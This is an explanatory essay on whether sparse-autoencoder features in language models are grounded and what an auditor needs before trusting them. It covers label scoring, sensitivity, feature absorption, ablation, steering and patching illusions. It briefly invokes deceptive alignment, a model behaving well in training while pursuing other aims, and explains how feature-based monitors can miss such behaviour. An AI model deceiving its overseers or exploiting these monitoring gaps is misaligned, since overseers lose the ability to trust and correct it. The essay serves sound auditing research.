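# What makes a learned feature grounded, and what an auditor should require of one

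## What is a learned feature, and what would make one grounded?

Mechanistic interpretability research studies how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it as well as the text it produces. One of its main products is the learned feature, a direction in a language model's internal activity that a second, smaller network has identified and somebody has labelled with a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". Safety researchers want such features because tests of outward behaviour have limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, argues that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other ends. An auditor is anyone who investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour,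 aims or capabilities, and would therefore like to look inside it. How much an auditor should trust a feature depends on what the feature is and how it was produced.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer adds its results to the list it received, so an activation is the token's starting list plus whatever the components so far have added. A list of *d* numbers is also an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, and the "directions" in a model are arrows of this kind.

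The obvious way to read an activation is one coordinate at a time. When a coordinate is the output of a single computing unit, that unit is called a neuron. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as one that is high on the word "blue", near zero elsewhere, and pushes the output towards blue things when a researcher turns it up. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

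The leading explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks trained on artificial data. These networks represented more concepts than they had dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so when there are more concepts than dimensions, measuring one concept also picks up others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out this interference in a small case, where three concepts have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, with strength *t*, measuring the activation along each direction gives *t* for that concept and −*t*/2 for the other two. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three concepts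 are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel, the activation is zero, and no method can tell that text from one with none of them. Superposition works because concepts are sparse, meaning that any one piece of text involves few of them.

A polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition. Two neurons can store two concepts at right angles, without crowding, and both will still be polysemantic if the concepts' directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from crowding.

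The approach also assumes that concepts are directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues separate a weak version, on which some concepts have this form, from a strong version, on which all do. Experiments that read or push models along single directions give the weak version good support. The strong version has counterexamples, including concepts spread over several interacting dimensions. A tool that looks only for directions will describe such a concept in pieces or miss it.

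### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is meant to undo the packing. It is a small network trained on many activations from an already trained model, and it learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss.

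The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The product $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ measures how far the activation points along the encoder's arrow for that feature, $b_i$ shifts the threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature fires when its strength is above zero.

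The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

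The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes firing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. The SAE needs this penalty because it has far more features than the activation has numbers. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without it, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything. But too large a penalty loses information. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token.

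An SAE's full set of features is its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

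The loss contains no term for meaning, and none for what the model goes on to do with the activation.

### Why good reconstruction does not settle the features

A model might store "legal text" along the first axis of a two-number activation and "French" along the second, with later layers using each separately. A token from a French contract might then have the activation (3, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs this activation as 3 times the first plus 1 times the second. A different dictionary, with a feature along (0.95, 0.32), reconstructs it as 3.16 times that one direction. Both reconstructions are perfect up to rounding, but the first dictionary uses two features, for legal text and for French, while the second uses a single feature that a reader would probably call "French legal text".

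The penalty on firing favors the wrong dictionary, since it is 4λ for the first and 3.16λ for the second. If law and French always appeared together in this proportion, training would settle on the combined feature, even though the model represents the two separately. If they often appeared apart, training would need the separate directions, because the combined feature alone could not accurately reconstruct the activation for a text in English law, which might be (3, 0). A larger dictionary could hold all three features. The penalty on the French contract would then be lowest if only the combined feature fired, so the feature for French would not fire on a text written in French.

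Real dictionaries have the same problem in thousands of dimensions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that many combinations of directions and firing strengths can produce the same reconstruction, especially when features outnumber dimensions. Some theorems guarantee recovery of the true directions, but Shi and colleagues stress that each depends on assumptions about how the data arose, and that a recognisable label is not evidence that a real model meets those assumptions.

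Even fixing the directions would not determine which features fire. If a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and two features can fire at once, then (3, 1) is 3 times the first axis plus 1 times the second, or equally 2 times the first axis plus 1.41 times the diagonal. Both reconstructions are exact, but they use different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a general version in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. For some dictionaries, given any encoder that uses all the directions and stays within a given error, there is another that is just as accurate but switches on different features for a nontrivial share of the inputs. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that every trained SAE has one. They also prove that the firing becomes nearly unique when the directions that fire on the data are close enough to perpendicular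 and occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Two features that always fire together, as in the French contract, violate the last condition.

A feature can be wrong in three ways. Its direction may combine things the model represents separately, or split something the model represents as one. It may fail to fire where the model represents the concept, or fire where the model doesn't. Even if the direction and firing pattern are both right, the label may misdescribe them.

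### Where the label comes from

An SAE's features come with numbers but no descriptions, so they have to be labeled afterward. Usually, a program runs a large collection of texts through the model and keeps the few passages that activate a feature most strongly. A language model then writes a phrase describing what those passages have in common. Shu and colleagues describe a refinement that prunes each passage to the words needed to keep at least half of the activation, which finds more of the relevant examples but loses some precision. They also describe a method that ignores input texts and instead lists the vocabulary words whose output codes line up best with the feature's direction. The resulting label describes what the feature promotes in the output, which may differ from what activates it.

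The procedure samples only a feature's strongest activations, and the feature can behave differently at weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. A label based on the strongest examples is accurate for those but too narrow for the rest. Researchers can score a label by how well it predicts the feature's firing on new texts, but they do this after the SAE has finished training, so the label plays no part in shaping the feature.

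### A working definition of "grounded"

Interpretability research has no settled technical definition of "grounded", and researchers use even "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits, and attributes this to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word also sometimes names a component inside the model and sometimes the property in the world that the component stands for. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content. If a direction in a dictionary stands for deception, the direction is the vehicle and deception is the content. It is therefore safer to use "feature" for the direction and its firing, and "concept" for what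 people take it to be about.

A workable definition is then that a feature is grounded to the extent that it reflects something the model represents and uses, and is not an artefact of the tool, the data or the label. (Harnad's symbol grounding problem is a different one, about how symbols come to have meaning at all.)

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives the most useful account here of what "represents and uses" means. Harding takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept (information, use and the possibility of error) and turns them into tests on a model's activations.

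Information means that an observer can learn something about the property from the activations. We test for this by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the property from the activations, then checking its predictions on inputs not used in training. Success gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the property $Z$ and the activation $h$, $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, which is how much knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$.

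An activation can carry information about a property without representing it, however. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, yet does not represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does depends on that information. The condition of use therefore requires the model to draw on the information in performing its task. Harding would test this by altering an activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the model's performance gets worse. Such an edit is difficult to make. It has to work against every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, and it may damage information about other properties because one activation carries information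 about many at once.

The possibility of error is less intuitive. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains this by saying the model classed "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation makes sense only if an internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun, and later layers process the sentence accordingly. A state that stood for whatever triggered it could never be wrong, so it could not explain a mistake.

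Not everyone keeps this condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, and Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation is predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. This definition covers information and use, but not error. The condition seems worth keeping for audits. When a feature labelled "deception" fires on an honest text, the label may be wrong, the SAE's encoder may have misfired, or the model may have represented the text as deceptive. Only in the last case should later layers process the text as deceptive, which an auditor can check.

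Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, to be applied relative to a stated task. For features, this means that grounding comes in degrees, and that a feature may be grounded for one behaviour but play no role in another. Grounding also doesn't require a single correct dictionary. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, since mechanisms in biology and neuroscience rarely have one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. If later layers made some use of "French legal text" as a unit, the combined feature would be grounded as well as the separate ones.

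Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a feature meets this definition. Input-side evidence comes from the texts on which the feature does and does not fire. Output-side evidence comes from removing the feature's contribution (ablation) or adding a multiple of its direction (steering), then measuring the effect on the model's behavior. Stability is how reliably the feature reappears when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random starting point (seed) or with a different dictionary size. Universality is whether separately trained models have a matching feature.

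Input-side evidence mainly helps show whether a feature carries information, and output-side evidence mainly helps show whether the model uses it. Testing for error requires both kinds, because it takes a text on which the feature fires wrongly and an output that follows from the mistake. Stability and universality have no counterpart among Harding's conditions, because her tests begin with a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. An SAE learns its directions during training, so someone has to check whether another run would learn them too.

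### What an auditor stakes on a feature

How much of this evidence an auditor needs depends on how the feature will be used. The least demanding use is as a warning that prompts a person to look more closely at the transcript when the feature fires. A false alarm wastes some time, and it hardly matters whether the direction helps produce the output, as long as the firing correlates with what the auditor is worried about. It may instead correlate with something related. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

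An explanation requires more of a feature. An auditor might report that a model gave a false answer because it represented the question as a test. This is a causal claim, and it fails if the direction, the firing or the label is wrong. An auditor or developer may also want to change behaviour, for instance by suppressing a feature to see what the model does without it. This can work even if the label is poor, but it depends on what the edit does, including any unintended effects on other behaviour.

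The most demanding use of features is the all-clear, in which an auditor finds every relevant feature inactive and takes this as a reason to think the model is not doing the thing in question. This inference holds only if the dictionary contains a feature for the concept, the feature fires whenever the model represents the concept, and the model has no other way of representing it. The last requirement is hard to establish even for a concept that researchers can already manipulate. For example, a known direction steers models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that its success does not show that it captures everything about how a model represents refusal. Some of the activation also lies outside the dictionary. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries are guaranteed to explain only 65% of the variance, so up to 35% belongs to no feature, and inactive features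 provide no information about that part.

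## What does it show that a feature fires on the right inputs?

An auditor looking through a dictionary of a million features usually sees each one as a label with a few example texts. Since a language model wrote the label from those examples, the obvious check is whether the label also predicts where the feature fires in other texts. Researchers have automated this check, and when they call a feature "interpretable" they often mean that its label passed. A pass is good evidence that the label fits the texts on which the feature fires, but much weaker evidence that the feature will fire whenever a text fits the label, as a warning system requires.

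### Scoring a label

Simulation scoring came first and was developed for neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and write a short explanation of the pattern. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so it is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and about 0 when the explanation is no help. The OpenAI team released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in the 2019 language model GPT-2. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

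A label can score well on simulation tests and still be too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every text on which this feature fires, but it also covers texts such as "the bus stop", on which the feature doesn't fire. Simulation tests have traditionally left such texts out.

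Detection scoring also includes inputs where the feature does not fire. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a feature's label and a short passage, and had it judge whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. They tested each feature on 100 passages where it fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it does not. A label scores well if the model can use it to tell the two groups apart. With an open model as judge, this costs about $590 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

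In detection, the judge considers whole passages, so a label can score well even if it picks out the right kind of passage but the wrong word in it. A variant called fuzzing marks particular tokens and has the judge decide whether the marking is correct. This catches that mistake, but a label that names the right word can still score well even if it ignores the context required for the feature to fire. Human ratings of labels correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so no single score can safely replace human ratings.

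The result also depends heavily on how researchers choose the test passages. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, so a label that mentions only Socrates gets perfect accuracy, because the right answer is always "does not fire". Testing equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages avoids this, but random non-firing passages are easy to reject, since most have nothing to do with the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which is typical of careful recent practice, adds up to 50 harder passages, on which the feature is off but another feature with a similar direction fires.

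### Precision and sensitivity

Precision is the share of the texts on which a feature fires that contain the concept. Sensitivity, which many researchers call recall, is the share of the texts containing the concept on which the feature fires. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 texts, of which 50 mention bribery, and a feature labelled "bribery" fires on 20, of which 18 do:

| | Mentions bribery | Does not mention it | Total |
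|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Feature does not fire | 32 | 948 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 18/20, or 90%, and sensitivity is 18/50, or 36%. Someone who reads the 20 texts sees almost only bribes and can't tell that 32 others are missing.

The problem would hardly affect the detection score. A judge who applied the label perfectly would be right about 18 of the 20 firing texts (90%) and 948 of the 980 others (97%), which gives a score of about 93% on a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts. The missed bribery texts barely lower the score because they make up only 3% of the non-firing texts.

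*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets a stricter standard, by which a label is right if the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. This requires both sensitivity ("all") and precision ("only"). Researchers can compute both exactly on synthetic data, because they decide which concepts each input contains. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this for every feature in a dictionary. For a real model, someone has to find or write the texts that contain the concept.

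If a feature fails to fire on texts written to fit its label, the label may be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples. Existing labels described one feature as responding to web development instructions and another as responding to third-person singular verbs, but neither feature fired on texts written to fit its label. Better labels were the programming language Dart for the first and the word "Hates" in film titles for the second. A feature may fire reliably on such titles and still do badly when tested as a detector of verbs.

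### Measuring sensitivity without a label

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using their labels, so that a bad label isn't mistaken for a bad feature. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets on which a feature fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly in a sample of two million tokens. The model then wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

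They applied the test to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers showed people 62 that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with genuine examples and unrelated texts. The judges rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the genuine examples. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million.

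Only about 6% of the well-labelled features failed on half or more of the texts, but that figure leaves out many features. The team excluded any that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets, or that stopped firing when they shortened the surrounding text. In the dictionary of a million features, these exclusions removed 79%. The new texts also closely resemble the snippets. If a "bribery" feature fires only on payments to officials, GPT-4.1-mini will write more stories about officials, and the feature will pass even though it misses a bribed referee. An auditor starts from the concept rather than the snippets, and so may find a much lower sensitivity than this test measures.

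Rarer features look less reliable in more recent work. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded texts on which a TopK SAE feature fired and counted how often it still fired. In their largest SAE for GPT-2, features that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of activations still fired after only 47% of the rewordings in the main held-out test. Many of these features barely rank in the top *k*, so a small change in the activation moves other features above them. In one case, a feature in 128th place, the last in the top *k*, fell to 155th after a rewording that preserved the sentence's content. Some of the losses may be legitimate, since a feature that tracks a particular word should stop firing when that word is removed.

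The two studies disagree about which SAEs are most likely to have features with low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew and rose when more features could fire at once. Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size had almost no effect, and that sensitivity for rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when *k*, the number of features that can fire at once, went from 32 to 128. The studies measured different features with different texts, so both may be right. But an auditor cannot infer a feature's sensitivity from the SAE's settings and has to measure it.

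### Why the strongest examples mislead

The classic demonstration predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from questions on the website Quora were about the meanings of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list on its own would have suggested a clear label, but the three labels would have been different.

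Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets. Across four collections of text, each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns. Directions chosen at random did just as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their top sets. (Labels can also score highly on networks with random weights, which a later section covers.)

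Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and resemble one another. Their resemblance therefore doesn't establish what the direction means. Each collection of text occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the same direction picks out a different cluster in each collection. Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. In any one collection, for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction. For 1.9% of pairs, this happened in all four collections.

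SAE features may be more consistent across datasets than BERT's neurons, but an auditor who wants to use one on an AI agent's transcripts should still check it on transcripts, even if its examples from web pages look convincing.

Weak activations need checking too, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature showed. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on examples from the whole range of activations had better coverage than labels based on the strongest examples, though some became too vague to be useful. The features themselves are part of the problem. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed people five passages, four of which activated a feature, and asked them to pick the one that didn't. People were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the four came from the strongest tenth of activations.

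In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one activated it at a different strength. If a feature meant the same thing whenever it fired, nobody could pick out the odd passage more often than chance, which is 20%. A language model picked it out 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest. So an auditor who reads only the strongest examples, then sets an alarm for any activation above zero, doesn't know what kind of text will set off most of the alarms.

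### Feature absorption

Some misses are a consequence of how SAEs are trained. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the correct answer is always known. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", which had its own feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, where a general feature stays off because a narrower one fires in its place.

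The penalty on firing encourages this, just as it favoured a single feature for "French legal text" in the previous section. If the direction of the "short" feature also contains the "starts with S" direction, the "short" feature can reconstruct the word by itself at a lower penalty. The "starts with S" feature must then stay off, or the reconstruction would include its direction twice. Unlike with the French contract, this never causes an error elsewhere, because "short" always starts with S.

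Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of examples, occurred only alongside another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped firing whenever both were present. Its precision was still perfect, but it now missed a fifth of the examples containing its concept.

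The missing information was still present in Gemma. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect vanished when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction before ablating it. So the model was using the letter, but an auditor watching the "starts with S" feature would have seen no sign of it.

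Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, hundreds in all, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably understates absorption, since it counts only cases in which a single narrower feature dominates and the general one is completely off. No SAE feature detected first letters as well as a simple probe trained directly on them. If an auditor already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a probe may therefore be the better detector.

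A concept can also be split by context. Zhang and Wang describe features that have nearly the same direction but fire in different places, so no single feature covers the concept. In one SAE, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", but adding either direction made the model more likely to output the same word. Combining concepts can also cause misses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that, in experiments with artificial data, inputs containing two concepts rarely activated the wrong features, but some features that fired on each concept alone stayed off when the two appeared together.

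An auditor who watches only a general "deception" feature might miss phishing emails, because that feature may stay off when the dictionary also has a phishing feature. Watching a group of related features would help if the auditor can find them all. A later section covers whether deception features do fail to fire when they should.

### Why misses cost more than false alarms

In the bribery example, a reviewer who reads all 20 flagged texts finds that two don't mention bribery, and so learns the feature's precision. Reading those texts doesn't reveal the 32 that the feature missed. To estimate sensitivity, the auditor has to search the 980 texts on which the feature was off, where a random sample of 100 would contain about three that mention bribery, or write new bribery texts to test it on.

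An auditor also needs to know whether the misses are random. If the feature had an independent 36% chance of catching each case, a model that offered bribes in ten transcripts would trigger it at least once 99% of the time, since 1 − 0.64¹⁰ is about 0.99. But absorption can make the feature miss a whole kind of case. If it never fires on bribes disguised as consulting fees, a model could offer a thousand of them without triggering it. Average sensitivity would hide this, so an auditor should test each important kind of case separately.

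False alarms also cause problems, especially when the behaviour is very rare. A feature that fires wrongly on 1% of a million transcripts gives reviewers 10,000 false alarms to read. But reviewers can see these errors and reduce them by raising the threshold or adding a second filter, whereas they won't correct for misses they don't know about.

### What input-side evidence is good for

The main advantage of input-side evidence is that an auditor can afford to collect it for a whole dictionary. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features would cost about $200, and at their prices detection scoring would add roughly $6,000. Input-side evidence can also rule out labels early. A feature that does not fire on a varied set of texts about bribery is a poor bribery detector, so the auditor doesn't need to test what happens when somebody changes it.

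Evidence about when features fire is also a good source of hypotheses, particularly for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Comparing how often features fire in two sets of texts can reveal unexpected differences. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier work in which a feature for being surprised or shocked predicted greater engagement with news, and a feature for food safety problems predicted lower restaurant ratings. Researchers can check these hypotheses against the texts themselves, whether or not the language model uses the features.

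A claim about the model requires that the model uses the feature, and no collection of texts can establish this. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. The model might use it to capitalise the next word or to count sentences, and the neuron would activate on the same texts either way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons by intervening on the neurons, and found that even the most confident explanations had little to no causal efficacy.

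The same can happen with SAE features that fire on almost exactly the right inputs. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages, including one made of arithmetic expressions. They found a feature that fired exactly when a sequence needed one more expression to be complete, as if the model were keeping count. If the model relied on this feature, forcing it to its maximum should have made the model stop after one more expression. The researchers set it to its maximum, to zero and to the negative of its maximum, but the model's behaviour did not change, and it still produced eight more expressions when a sequence needed eight.

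## What does it show that changing a feature changes the output?

Menon and colleagues had to change the counting feature and measure the model's behavior to learn that the model did not rely on it. Ablation removes an active feature, and steering adds a feature whether or not it is already active. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a feature in a particular text. The SAE rebuilds the activation $\mathbf{x}$ as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, a sum of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ with strengths $f_i$. Taking feature $j$ out of the sum gives

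$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{-j} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The researcher runs the remaining layers once from each version and compares the logits, which are the scores the model gives every word in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, write the effect as

$$\Delta_j = \phi(\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{-j}) - \phi(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

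where $\phi$ stands for the rest of the model.

The comparison starts from the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ because the SAE loses information even when no feature is removed. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 10 in the untouched model, 8.5 when the model runs on the reconstruction, and 8.3 when the feature is also removed. Removing the feature seems to lower the logit by 1.7 if the baseline is the untouched model, but reconstruction error causes 1.5 of that drop and removing the feature causes only 0.2. Another fair method is to add the reconstruction error back after removing the feature, so that the missing feature is the only difference from the untouched model.

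Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Steering tests whether activating a feature is enough to produce a behaviour. It also works on texts in which the feature is off, where ablation would have nothing to remove.

A model may still use the information a feature represents even if ablating the feature has no effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point to earlier work in which normally inactive components compensated for one that researchers had removed. The information may also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, test for this by replacing each activation with its average over the task's prompts plus the SAE's reconstruction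 error. If the model can still do the task, the reconstruction error carries enough information by itself, and an auditor can conclude little from an ablation that has no effect.

A different weakness of steering is that the multiplier $\alpha$ has no natural upper limit, and a large one produces activations that no text would produce. The later layers learned to process activations that come from text, so their response to other activations is weak evidence of how the model normally works. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example with a feature that promotes the word "hair". At a moderate strength, the model continued "She saw" with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess, but at a high strength it wrote "hair" over and over. Such collapse is common enough to affect whole experiments. In *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026),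 an automatic filter discarded about 24% of the outputs from one layer as degenerate.

### When an edit opens a pathway the model does not use

An edit can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues studied activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. If the model then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", because the copied part came from a run on the Eiffel Tower, that part seems to hold the landmark's location. To patch along a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, the researcher copies only the component along it:

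$$\mathbf{x}_B + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_A - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Changing a feature can change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a tiny network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is just $x$. Only the third number normally affects the output, since the first isn't used to compute it and the second is always zero. Suppose we then run the network on the input 1, but replace the component of its hidden numbers along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the component from a run on the input 5. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the direction combines the first two numbers, so the difference in the first number between the two runs changes the second, which stays at zero whenever the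 network runs normally. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the patch has found where the network stores its input.

The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and break off before saying whom John gives something to. The right next word is "Mary". They looked for a direction encoding the order of the names, using distributed alignment search. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes this as a supervised method that learns directions that produce a desired output when researchers swap them between inputs. In one of the model's internal processing layers, patching along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the layer's entire activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. When the team removed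 the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the running total passed between layers reversed the preference, even after the same removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such results as facts about how networks spread information across many units. They also argue that the removal test fails on directions that are plainly right. When they applied it to the third number of the tiny network, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8. This figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than one unit. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but when the direction is rescaled to one unit, (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patching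 formula gives hidden numbers of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after this treatment, so the tiny network doesn't show whether the test works.

Their other objection is stronger. The direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% for a direction they had found in another model, so they think the search failed rather than succeeded in a misleading way. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how much the model's preference between answers changes, because several components often share a signal and changing one of them may not be enough to change the answer.

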